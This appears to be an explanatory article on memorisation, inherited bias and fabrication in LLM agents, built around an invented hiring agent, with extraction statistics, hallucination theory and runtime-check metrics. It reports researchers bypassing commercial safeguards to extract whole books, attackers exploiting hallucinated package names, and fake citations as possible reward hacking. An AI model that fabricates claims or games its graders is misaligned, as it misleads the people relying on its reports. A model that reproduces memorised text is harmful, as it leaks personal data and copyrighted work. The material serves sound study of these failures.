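# Memorised training data, inherited bias and confident fabrication in LLM agents, and the runtime checks that detect them

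## What are the three failures, and what is a runtime check?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text and is trained on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, calling tools such as search, databases or email and acting on what they return. The model may reproduce passages or personal details from its training data, treat groups of people differently without good reason, or state false things as confidently as true ones. An agent can act on such text before anyone has read it. Runtime checks are tests that operators apply to an input, a generation step, an output, a tool call or a stream of logged outputs while the system is in use.

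An invented example shows all three failures in one run. A logistics company uses an LLM agent to recruit a warehouse manager. The agent opens a folder of 60 CVs, searches the web for the applicants' past employers and scores every applicant out of ten. It then writes the scores into the company's database and emails a report to the head of operations. Applicants who score below six get an automatic rejection that evening, before the head of operations opens the report the next morning.

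The report's introduction, on hiring in the logistics trade, contains a paragraph that matches a 2021 magazine article almost word for word. The agent never opened that article during the run, so the text came from the model itself. This is an example of *memorisation*, in which a model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) encode a specific training sequence. *Extraction* is getting a model to reproduce such a sequence in its output. The copied paragraph is *near-verbatim*, meaning identical to its source except for small differences within a stated tolerance.

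Further down, Claire Whitmore has a score of 7.1, while Adaeze Okafor, with almost the same experience, has 5.8 and has been sent a rejection. That may be *bias*, a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model treats or describes groups. One pair of scores isn't enough to tell, because the CVs differ in small ways and the same CV can get a different score on a second run. A *counterfactual test* would rerun Okafor's CV with only the name changed, and compare the results over many repetitions and many CVs.

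The entry for a third applicant, Tomasz Zielinski, lists a safety auditor's certificate from 2019 that appears in neither his CV nor any search result. This is *fabrication*, a specific false or unsupported statement presented as fact, which much of the literature calls "hallucination". The claim lacks *grounding*, which is support in a document or tool result that the system received. The alternative was *abstention*, which here would have meant stating that the files contain no information about certificates.

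### How the agent produces its text

Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in text taken mostly from the web, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The developer then tunes the model on human preferences. People, or models standing in for them, compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

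When the trained model runs, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why one prompt can yield different answers. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on these activations, and it can sometimes detect a property of the text from them.

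The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model has about a 60% chance of producing the passage word for word. At 0.3 for each token, the chance is below one in 10²⁶. A high probability is evidence of memorisation only if it is too high for the text's predictability to explain, since a model will also continue "one, two, three, four" with near certainty.

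An agent adds a loop around this process:

1. The operator's software sends the model its instructions, the task and a description of the available tools.
2. The model generates either an answer or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text such as a search query or a database command.
3. The software executes the call and appends the result to the text that the model receives.
4. The model generates again from the longer text, until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

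Instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and the model's own earlier output therefore all reach the model as one stream of tokens, as Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for agents, points out. Once the invented certificate is in the stream, the step that computes Zielinski's score can treat it like a line from his CV. In software development, attackers can exploit such inventions. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, security guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes how attackers can look for package names that coding assistants often make up, then publish malicious packages under those names, so that a developer who trusts the suggestion installs the attacker's code.

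### What the three failures are not

Suppose the report also gives a mobile number for an applicant's former manager. If the number is in a CV or another file the agent opened, the agent has passed on data it received during the run, perhaps to someone with no right to see it. That is also a leak, but the remedy is to set permissions for which files the agent may open and who may receive its output. Memorisation covers only what the model retains from training. If the number appears nowhere in the material the agent received, the model may have memorised it from an old staff directory, or it may have made it up. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that models may also correctly infer personal details by combining scattered pieces of information.

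The digits look the same in all these cases. Searching the run's records can show whether the agent received the number. Telling a memorised number from an invented one requires an outside reference, such as the training text or a telephone directory.

Fabrication also differs from deliberate deception. Zielinski's certificate is a fabrication whether or not anything in the model represents it as false. Calling it deception would require evidence that the model had the correct information and produced the falsehood to achieve some goal, such as getting a high score to end the task sooner. The sentence in the report does not provide that evidence, so investigators would have to examine the model's written reasoning, its activations or its behaviour under different incentives.

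An error that the agent copies from a bad source differs from a fabrication. If a web page wrongly names Zielinski as a site director and the report repeats it, the statement is false but grounded. A check that compares the report with the retrieved page will pass it, and only a better source will expose it. Conversely, a model may guess that the applicant holds a certificate and be right. The statement is true, but it counts as a fabrication here because the report had no basis for it. NIST's definition likewise goes beyond false content to include content that departs from the input or contradicts the model's earlier statements.

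The definition of bias should also exclude differences that the task justifies, such as a lower score for an applicant without a required licence. When a gap between groups has no such obvious reason, it can be hard to choose the right baseline for comparison, as NIST acknowledges. For its examples, NIST chose cases in which a person ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. Unequal quality of service also counts as bias, as when a model reads CVs in English more accurately than CVs in other languages.

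### What a runtime check can observe

Tests before release cannot replace checks during use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They support continued measurement because controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use, and because a model may behave differently when it receives the same input again. They use "monitoring" to mean any measurement after deployment, including field studies and incident reports. Runtime checks are the kind of monitoring that examines the running system's own inputs, outputs and internal signals.

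The signals a check can use depend on who runs the check. Many companies rent a closed model, whose weights the vendor keeps private, and can only send it text and receive text back.

| Signal | Use in the recruitment example | Can an outside customer of a closed model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | Search the report for copied passages or personal data | Yes, though vendors often withhold the model's intermediate reasoning or return only a summary |
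| Documents and tool results | Look for the certificate in the CV and the search results | Yes, if the customer's own software runs the tools; a search on the vendor's servers may return only links and excerpts |
| Token probabilities | See whether the certificate's date was a near-certain prediction or one option among many | Sometimes; some vendors return them for certain models, usually for the chosen token and a few alternatives |
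| Activations | Apply a probe for unsupported claims | No; this takes access to the weights, which the vendor has, as does anyone who runs a model with published weights |
| Repeated samples | Ask for the certificate's date ten times and compare the answers | Yes, at the cost of extra calls |
| Logs of many runs | Compare scores across hundreds of applicants | Yes for the customer's own runs, no for those of other customers |

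The signals are better suited to detecting some of the three failures than others. The copied paragraph and the certificate each appear in a single report, where a check may find them before the email goes out. The gap between Whitmore and Okafor takes many outputs to interpret, so a bias check needs either logs or deliberate reruns. For copied text, a customer also lacks the training data to compare it with, which no signal from the run can supply. NIST notes that most developers do not disclose their specific data sources.

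The final report is also only one of the places where text leaves the system. According to Respan's account of OWASP's 2026 guidance, data can escape through tool-call arguments, reasoning traces and logs. If the agent pastes a memorised phone number into a web search, the search company receives it even if the number never appears in the report.

### How to score a check

Suppose a check examines 1,000 factual claims from recruitment reports, and careful human reviewers later establish that 50 of them were fabrications.

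| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose a check examines 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are real failures, and flags 40 of the failures and 95 of the sound outputs. Its *recall*, the share of real failures it catches, is 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags, is 10%. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are real failures, is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alarms are false.

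Precision depends heavily on how common the failure is. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were fabrications, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Precision would drop to about 7%. A check that looks good on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims can therefore raise too many false alarms in practice, especially over a long run with many steps.

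Most checks produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more sound claims. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a check's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random sound output, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table can be treated as the results of a check with only two scores, "alarm" and "no alarm". In 72% of random pairs of one fabricated and one sound claim, only the fabricated claim raises an alarm, and in 26% both get the same verdict, so the AUROC is 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85. It would be the same with 10 fabrications as with 50, so a good AUROC does not guarantee good precision.

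All four measures need a unit to count, which may be a claim, a report or a whole run. For bias, the natural unit is a set of comparisons, because a single score isn't right or wrong the way a claim about a certificate is.

### How NIST and OWASP classify the failures

NIST's guide, AI 600-1, lists twelve risks. It calls fabrication "confabulation", defined as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because these words attribute human characteristics to software. Bias falls under "Harmful Bias or Homogenization". Homogenization refers to overly uniform output, and NIST warns elsewhere of correlated failures when many employers or lenders rely on the same model. Memorisation has no heading of its own. Personal details from training data come under "Data Privacy", where NIST uses the term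 "data memorization", and copyrighted passages come under "Intellectual Property". NIST published the guide in July 2024 and is now revising the parent document, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

OWASP keeps one list of ten security risks for applications that use language models and another for agents. In the current language-model list, which OWASP (2026) released in August, the closest entry to memorisation is Sensitive Information Disclosure, in second place. That rank is weak evidence about training data in particular, because the entry also covers other kinds of leak. The previous edition, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, covered both careless inclusion of data in training and responses that show one user another user's details. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the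 typical case as sensitive data that users accidentally enter and that later appears in other interactions. A separate entry, Hidden Context Exposure, covers leaks of the instructions and other background material that an application places in the model's input.

Fabrication comes under Misinformation, which rose from ninth place to seventh. The entry also covers incomplete and misleading output, and its listed causes include ambiguous prompts and biased data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, classified the 6,639 with enough detail, and based a quarter of the ranking on them and three quarters on a vote of practitioners. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list. Public incident databases are an uneven sample, so the gap is weak evidence of how often models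 fabricate, but it does suggest that practitioners underrate the damage.

The agent list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), has no entry for any of the three failures, but it describes two risks that a fabrication could contribute to. In Cascading Failures, false signals spread through automated pipelines, and in Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. Concealment by the agent itself falls under another entry, Rogue Agents. Neither OWASP list has an entry for unequal treatment of groups, although Respan notes that OWASP's separate AI Testing Guide covers fairness. A company that built its checks from the two lists alone could test the recruitment agent for leaks and false claims without ever comparing Whitmore's score with Okafor's.

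## Why does training on web text produce all three?

Copying, bias and fabrication all arise partly from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of web text. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the average *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This loss does not depend on whether a passage is private, fair or true.

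A model gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in the text. Suppose the words "The warehouse manager said that" occur 1,000 times, followed by "he" in 800 cases and "she" in 200. If the model gives "he" the probability q and "she" the rest, its average loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8, the same skew as in the text. The skew can grow when the model is used, because software that always picks the most probable token would write "he" every time.

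The same rule leads to copying when a passage, such as a licence notice, reads the same on every page where it appears, because the best probability for each of its tokens is then close to 1. By contrast, a fact about Tomasz Zielinski's certificates may occur once in the training text or not at all. The model then has almost no frequencies to match, so its prediction depends on similar sentences about other people. Those sentences name a certificate and a year, so the output probably will too.

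### Why repeated text comes back word for word

Each repetition of a passage in the training data pushes the weights further towards reproducing it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review, cites an experiment in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on a version without duplicates. The likelihood of reproduction also rises faster than the number of repetitions, so a passage that occurs ten times is more than ten times as likely to be reproduced as one that occurs once.

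Larger models memorise more, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size, and they do so earlier in training. According to Xiong and colleagues, why size has this effect is still an open question. Models also tend to forget text from early in training unless it appears again, so they retain more from the later stages.

Whether a model reproduces a memorised passage depends on the prompt. "The company was founded in" could begin thousands of pages, but the first 200 words of a particular article have only one continuation in the training text. Studies in the survey found that extraction rises with the logarithm of prompt length between 50 and 950 tokens. An agent that has just retrieved the opening of a widely copied article may therefore be more likely to continue it from memory than a chatbot given a one-line question. One study also found that random sampling produced nearly twice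 as much leakage as always picking the most probable token.

### Between recall and invention

References to academic papers are convenient for studying the gradual shift from copying to invention, because a paper's citation count roughly indicates how often its details appear on the web. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. The model had no search tool and had to name five papers, but could leave a field blank if unsure. Niimi then checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

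For the real papers, Niimi used a language model to score how similar each generated reference was to the true one, with 1 as a near-perfect match. Similarity rose by about 0.06 with each doubling of the citation count, and citations explained 56% of the variation. A fitted S-shaped curve had its midpoint at about 90 citations, where recall began to replace guesswork. Nearly verbatim references started at 1,248 citations, but that figure is less exact than it looks because it is just the lowest count in the cluster of near-perfect matches.

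The link between citation count and accuracy also differed across the parts of a reference. Titles and first authors became reliable at fairly low citation counts, whereas co-authors and journals improved only from around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model produces a plausible year for the topic instead of recalling the paper's actual year. A high citation count did not always prevent errors. One reference took its author list from a paper with 19,612 citations but gave a title that matches none of those authors' papers.

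The study supports the view that memorisation is a matter of degree, so one sentence can contain a recalled name and an invented date. Its thresholds are hard to apply to other settings because they come from one model, one field, and papers that the model selected, half of which had more than about 800 citations. Niimi calculated them only from papers that exist, so they describe how accurately the model recalls a real paper's details, not the point at which it stops inventing papers.

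### Why rare facts lead to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof starts from a task that looks easier than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The paper then proves that

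error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

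A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output. If it assigns a high probability to a falsehood, it will sometimes generate that falsehood. The other failure is assigning a low probability to many true statements. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text, and nearly all the low-probability statements it could generate are false.

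A model cannot pass the test for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because it cannot work out a date that was missing from its training text. For these facts, the paper derives a lower bound on the error rate from the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once. The bound builds on Alan Turing's result that the share of observations seen once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated model gives dates for such people about as often as further text would, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

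The full bound subtracts some correction terms:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million birthday examples and 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 18%, minus any miscalibration. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90%, so the bound is uninformative. It is also uninformative for facts such as national capitals, which are almost never singletons and which models rarely get wrong.

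### Why grading rewards a guess

The bound applies to the base model, which has only been pretrained. Later tuning could in principle teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave some.

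*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly against 16.0%. But o4-mini also answered 76.8% of them wrongly, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more often.

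The proposed remedy is to charge for errors and to state the price in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering pays. At 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain.

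The *Nature* paper tried this on four leading models of early 2026, with a simple safeguard: the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised all four scores, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55. Developers who chose by score would therefore keep the safeguard only under the stated penalty. However, stating the penalty did not stop the models from guessing too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment did not train a model with stated penalties, so it did not test how much such training would reduce fabrication.

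### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the emphasis on grading. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, represents only associations between tokens, so where the training text is sparse it has to fill the gap with something that fits the pattern. No reward, they say, can enable it to detect that the facts are missing. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and makes the model abstain if the answer fails. It blocked every false answer in their tests.

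That result is a good argument for external checks wherever a database covers the question, but it is weaker evidence against incentives. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write "I don't know" as one more pattern, so the dispute is about whether anything inside the model can trigger it at the right moments. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers to mathematics problems without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. For that to work, the model must have some usable, if imperfect, signal of when to abstain.

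Another objection comes from computability theory. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be of little use for most tasks. The two positions differ mainly over whether a system that nearly always abstains should count as a counterexample.

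Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their papers, so most references should appear many times in the training text and the singleton rate should be low. The *Nature* paper acknowledges this and suggests instead that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Niimi's results fit that explanation, since generated references to papers with hundreds of citations still contained wrong details.

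The most direct test of whether tuning encourages fabrication also used references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before tuning and 56.7% after. A request for sources raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in tuned models than in base models. Naboulsi had predicted before running the tests that the increase would concentrate where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it didn't. Tuned models may invent sources simply because they have learned to follow instructions, including ones they cannot fulfil. Separating this explanation from the effect of the reward would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

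### How skewed text becomes bias

Web text over-represents some groups and places, and it pairs some groups with certain jobs or traits more often than others. Developers also filter the text before training, which can skew it further. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a filtered collection of web pages that Google built for training. About half of the sampled pages came from servers in the United States. One filter dropped every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual or offensive terms. It removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also among the most likely to be removed. Such a filter leaves a model fewer examples of the language and topics it removes, and the remaining examples may be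 unrepresentative.

More recently, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected the training text to the model's behaviour in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested more than 780 copies of models saved at successive points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" after a reference to Italy, and recorded how often the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. They measured skew in the training text using *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. If a nationality and "lazy" appear together four times as often as chance predicts, the value is 2 in base-2 logarithms.

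The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence in a pair more strongly when the text contained a stronger stereotyped association. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model, the bias score rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while general language ability was also improving quickly. Stereotypes and fluency seem to come from the same statistics, although a correlation cannot prove it.

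If bias comes from the training data, changing the data should change the bias, but the results are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by estimated quality raised the overall score on one test by 3.7 points for one collection of documents and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Even among ten models that differed only in their random starting point, the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19 points, while the overall score varied by less than 4.

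### Does the bias come from pretraining or from tuning?

Whether bias comes from pretraining or later tuning affects who can fix it, since few companies can afford to pretrain a model but many can tune one. Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias scores barely changed after pretraining. To find where in the network the preference arises, they added noise to the word for the group, then restored the original activations one position at a time. The positions that brought the preference back were largely the same before and after tuning.

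*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from tuning. The researchers tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random starting points for every combination. They measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same tuning data, and a comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral models supported this result. However, most of these biases concern faulty reasoning rather than the treatment of groups. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the experiment shows the influence of the pretrained model as a whole, not of the text alone.

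Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about national bias. They gave models from seven laboratories short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably, comparing each base model with its tuned version. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the tuned version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, tuning shifted the answers in favour of the developer's own country or region.

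Seven families are a small sample. A simple count of six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also considers the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.03). Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that their multiple-choice question does not reveal. Even so, the Qwen result is hard to explain by web text alone.

The findings are compatible if different biases have different origins. Stereotypes recur across millions of pages, and a model absorbs them during pretraining. Judgements about which government acted justly are closer to what developers deliberately shape in tuning. The two stages are not independent, however, because the *reward models* that judge answers in place of people during tuning usually start out as pretrained models themselves. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward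 models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when both learn from the same preference data. Some of the bias that appears during tuning may therefore come from the reward model's pretraining.

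## How much training data can deployed models reproduce?

The standard test for extraction takes 100 tokens of text from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 38 English words) exactly. The software usually picks the most probable token at every step, so each passage either passes or fails. In recent tests by developers, models reproduced about 1–4% of the passages, according to Stout (2026) in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper from the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research centre. Stout notes that this share of the passages tested is not the share of the training data that a model has memorised.

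Deployed systems mostly sample their tokens, so a model prompted with the opening of a passage has some probability p of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly on each try. This probability is the product of the 50 tokens' individual probabilities, so anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate it without generating any text. The chance of at least one exact copy in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, about 2,300 tries give a 90% chance. Even p = 0.001 requires the 50 correct tokens to have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.87.

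The pass-or-fail test can miss passages that are much more likely than that. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, had p = 0.1431 for one passage, so it would produce the exact text about once in seven tries. The standard test counts this passage as a failure because the model's preferred continuation differs from the book by a few tokens.

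### When does a match prove memorisation?

A model can also complete text that was not in its training data, if the continuation is predictable enough. In an extreme case, the prompt contains a passage and an instruction to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The model repeated passages from its training data and other passages at the same rate. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to elicit a given quotation, using another open model, Meta's Llama 2 13B. The method worked on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Llama 2's training data ended.

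Their remedy is a *matched comparison*. Researchers score the passage in question and then score a set of control passages from the same kind of source, with the same format and length, that cannot have been in the training data. Wikipedia entries from after the training cutoff are one example. The researchers then calculate

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

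where N is the number of controls. Suppose there are 99 controls and one of them scores at least as high as the passage. The p-value is then 2/100 = 0.02. If the model had never seen the passage either, all 100 ranks would be equally likely, and the passage would land in the top two only 2% of the time. A researcher who tolerates a false-positive rate of 5% would call the passage memorised, and one who tolerates only 1% would not. Ninety-nine controls cannot support a stricter standard than 1%, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. Statisticians call this procedure a conformal test.

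The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so a researcher who tests 1,000 unseen passages at the 2% level should expect about 20 false positives. It also depends on how well the controls match. A high p-value does not rule out memorisation, because a different prompt might still make the model reproduce the passage.

Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated after the cutoff. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 for 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. For 50-token continuations the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single control that turned out to overlap with the training data. A study that counts 10-token matches without controls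 can therefore include many false positives and report a rate ten times as high as a study of 50-token matches.

### Memorised text that will never come out

Matched comparisons can also reveal memorisation at probabilities far below 0.001. Cooper and colleagues took four books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a later book by the same author. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books. After removing older quotations from the later book, such as lines of Edgar Allan Poe in a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, they used the later book's highest score as the threshold for the earlier one.

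The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By these thresholds, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but effectively none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold is the maximum from one control book, so the false-positive rate is unknown. However, the percentages are not very sensitive to the exact threshold. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6%.

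A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to appear with 95% certainty. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage *extractably memorised* only if the matched comparison supports the claim of memorisation and the model is almost certain to produce the passage within a realistic number of tries. With an illustrative limit of 100,000 tries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

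These smaller figures matter more to an operator of agents, because only text that a model outputs can end up in a report. Even these figures overstate the risk in normal operation, since an agent rarely receives the exact 50 tokens that precede a passage in a novel, and nobody runs the same prompt 100,000 times.

### Whole books from production models

Commercial models have safeguards against copying, and customers often cannot see their token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words in the same order as in the book. Two models complied with plain requests, but the researchers had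 to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words |

Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result is weak evidence of how much of the rest it had memorised. The figures also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text.

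*Harry Potter* was unusual. The researchers tried thirteen books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of them, yet most experiments recovered 10% or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*. As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of them could continue even its opening.

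The vendors of all four models have since released several newer ones. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. According to Stout, newer generations often copy less than earlier ones in developers' own tests, because cleaner training data can offset the effect of greater size. The 2025 results show that vendors' safeguards could fail for whole books, but are a poor guide to the rate of copying in a current model.

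### What exact matching misses

An exact comparison misses copies that differ only slightly in spacing or punctuation. Near-verbatim copies are hard to count because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with just two tokens replaced. Random sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 needs about 100,000 samples. The beam-search method of Cooper and colleagues instead extends the 20 most probable partial continuations one token at a time. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that differ from the original by at most five tokens. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a near-verbatim copy, and finding it takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

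The *Gatsby* passage with an exact probability of 0.1431 had a near-verbatim probability of at least 0.716. Under the standard test, OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Counting every passage with an exact probability of at least 0.001 raised the share to 1.42%, and including near-verbatim copies raised it to 2.57%. The share stayed near zero for control passages from after the training cutoff. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, including near-verbatim copies added 1,606 passages that exact matching had missed at the same threshold. Many of the differences were trivial, such as an extra space after a dash.

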